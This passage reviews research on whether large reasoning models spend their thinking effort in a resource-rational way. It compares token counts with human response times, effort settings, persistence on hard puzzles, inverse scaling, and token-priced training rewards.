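Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any training reward for saving effort. The models did change method in the direction the theory predicts, but the study doesn't show that the change saved effort. Showing that would require making a model use each method on the same puzzles and comparing accuracy and text length, which the study measured in characters.

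Puzzle size also only weakly predicted which method the models used. The best statistical model scored 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no better than ignoring size and 1 means perfect prediction. Some of the noise may come from Kimi-K2, the language model that classified the methods, which agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Hu and colleagues also offer another explanation for longer reasoning on harder puzzles, which is that attention may be poor at keeping track of intermediate results, so the model has to write more of them down.

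### Seconds and tokens

Psychologists have long used response times to measure how demanding a problem is. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, compared people's response times with the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote on the same problems, which were of seven types. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and ARC was the most demanding.

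Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across the seven types. These strong correlations show that the model tends to think longer about problems that take people longer, but they don't measure whether it thinks for the right amount of time. A model that wrote ten times as many tokens as it needed on every problem would have the same correlations as an efficient one.

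Critics of the study raised a similar worry. Ivan Vankov and colleagues suspected that the models had merely learned to be wordy. They pointed out that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and they found that changing the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B made little difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six of the seven types. The correlation across types was about 0.89 at every setting. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same amount at every setting, but they wrote more for the harder of two kinds of sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, for instance when a sum had three numbers instead of two. A habit of wordiness would not produce such a consistent pattern. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already determined how a model divides its effort between problems.

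They left out one type, ARC, on which LeGris and colleagues found that the same setting raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 25% to 72%. The two results are consistent, because an efficient reasoner would ignore a larger allowance on easy sums and use it on puzzles it would otherwise fail. Testing only problems a model can already solve would miss the cases where extra effort helps most.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that people and models also showed similar effort and made similar errors in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for some facts. The match improved when the models could explore several lines of reasoning.

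### When to give up

The same problems may be hard for both people and models, but the two can still differ in how long they keep working on them. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas six reasoning models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

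Some people who failed apparently gave up early. The quickest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of the same length. On another task, which involved working out relations between things, failed attempts contained more repetition.

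The data can't show that people know when to stop and models don't, because each model tried each puzzle only once. The comparison is therefore between different models, not between one model's good and bad attempts. The result was also less clear on the relational task, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

A long failed attempt isn't necessarily a waste, either. As Wang points out, a resource-rational reasoner has to decide whether another step is worth the computation before knowing how the attempt will end. Someone who spends an hour on a puzzle with a good chance of solving it has chosen reasonably even if they don't solve it. Wang therefore proposes giving the same model different token budgets at random, many times per problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, the long attempts are useful on average, but if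 it levels off while the model keeps writing, the extra text is mostly waste.

There is stronger evidence that people use limited thinking time well. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* drew on more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer when further thought was more beneficial, and that this link was closer among better players. The comparisons of people's thinking time with models' token counts do not measure how much the extra thinking helped.

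### Effort in the wrong place

In some results, the amount of thinking is clearly out of proportion to the problem. DeepSeek-R1 wrote around 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*. The longer task contains the shorter one, so it should need at least as much work. R1 was also 12.5% less accurate on the longer task, which suggests that the extra tokens would have helped there.

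A reasoning model can also spend a lot of effort when a cheaper method is available. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt using a full chain of thought with several attempts that skipped it. On two sets of mathematical proofs, software could check whether any of the attempts had succeeded:

| Problems | One attempt with full reasoning | Several attempts without it |
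|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 34.8% solved, 744,000 tokens | 36.4% solved, 190,000 tokens |
| ProofNet | 5.5% solved, 605,000 tokens | 6.9% solved, 146,000 tokens |

The short attempts did slightly better using about a quarter of the tokens, but this depends on having a checker that can recognise the correct proof. Without one, making several attempts helps much less, so long reasoning may still be the better choice for ordinary questions.

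Longer reasoning can make answers worse as well as waste tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) found several tasks where this happened. In one, the model has to count someone's fruits, an apple and an orange, but the question also includes a 61% probability that they are particular varieties. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details like this as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted, but relied too much on how the problem was framed. In a task about predicting students' grades, longer reasoning could also lead models to replace sensible assumptions with misleading correlations.

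Deliberation also makes people do worse on some tasks, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks of this kind. On three of them, reasoning step by step clearly lowered the models' accuracy. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, from GPT-4o to the early reasoning model o1-preview. Those two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the figure may overstate the effect of reasoning.

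Saving effort can't be the cause of errors that increase when a model reasons for longer. A model that balanced accuracy against computation well would stop sooner on such tasks and get better answers.

In other cases extra reasoning helps but is expensive. A nudge steers people towards an option without removing any others, for example by selecting it in advance. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to them. But when an option was preselected, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at its low effort setting as at its minimal one, and more than 100 times as much at medium. The extra cost may be worthwhile when an agent is choosing a pension plan, but probably not when it is choosing a brand of soap.

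### Three ways of being bounded

Researchers use "bounded rationality" for at least three different things, which we can illustrate with three phones that have limited batteries. The first measures how much charge is left and dims the screen when it runs low. The second always dims the screen after thirty seconds, whatever the charge, because its engineers worked out that this usually saves power with little inconvenience. The third just has a small battery, does nothing to save power, and switches off when the battery is empty.

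A model that resembled the first phone would estimate, while working on a problem, how much further thinking would help and how much computation it would take. Oh and Gobet (2025) argue in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that common ways of organising a model's reasoning leave out part of this, because the model starts writing a solution and then checks or improves it without first assessing how hard the problem is or which method suits it. They cite a finding that models lose nearly 20% of their accuracy after a bad start and rarely recover.

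Training can produce something like the second phone. Oh and Gobet describe a method from 2024 by De Sabbata and colleagues, who put a price on each token during training. The reward for a chain of thought was

log(*p*<sub>with</sub> / *p*<sub>without</sub>) − γ × number of tokens

where *p*<sub>with</sub> and *p*<sub>without</sub> are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer with and without the chain, and γ is the price of a token.

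Suppose γ is 0.001 and a chain of 200 tokens raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90%. The gain is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the penalty for the tokens is 0.2, so the reward is 0.39. On an easier problem, the same chain might raise the probability only from 95% to 99%. The gain is then 0.04, the penalty is still 0.2, and the reward is −0.16. Training on this reward should therefore favour short chains on easy problems and longer ones on hard problems, and De Sabbata's models learned to reason this way.

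Such a model doesn't have to calculate how much thinking is worthwhile when it answers. It has learned habits that suited the penalty on thinking used in training, and it may keep them when a user wants a different balance between speed and accuracy because they need an answer at once or would lose a great deal from a mistake.

The reward matters because a model can learn to write long reasoning without learning when to use it. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which smaller models learned by copying the written reasoning of reasoning models trained by reinforcement. The average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.34 for the smaller models and 0.64 for the models they copied.

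The third phone corresponds to a model that merely runs into its limits. Every model is bounded in this sense, because it has a fixed number of layers and a maximum text length. When a model fails because it reached one of these limits, the failure doesn't show whether it used its capacity well.

Many of the results fit more than one of these descriptions. GPT-OSS-120B may find simpler rules at low effort because it has learned to stop at them, or because it has too few tokens to find better ones. The models in Apple's study wrote less as puzzles became too hard for them. They may have been responding to a poor chance of success, following a habit from training, or failing to sustain a long solution.

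To help separate the explanations, a tester could keep the problem and the effort setting the same, but tell the model in some runs that a mistake would be expensive and in others that each token is expensive. A model that weighs these expenses should think longer in the first case and less in the second, mainly on problems where extra thinking improves its answers. If it writes the same amount in both cases, it is probably following a fixed habit. If it writes more in the first case on every problem, even 2 + 2, it is responding to the warning without adjusting for whether more thinking would help.
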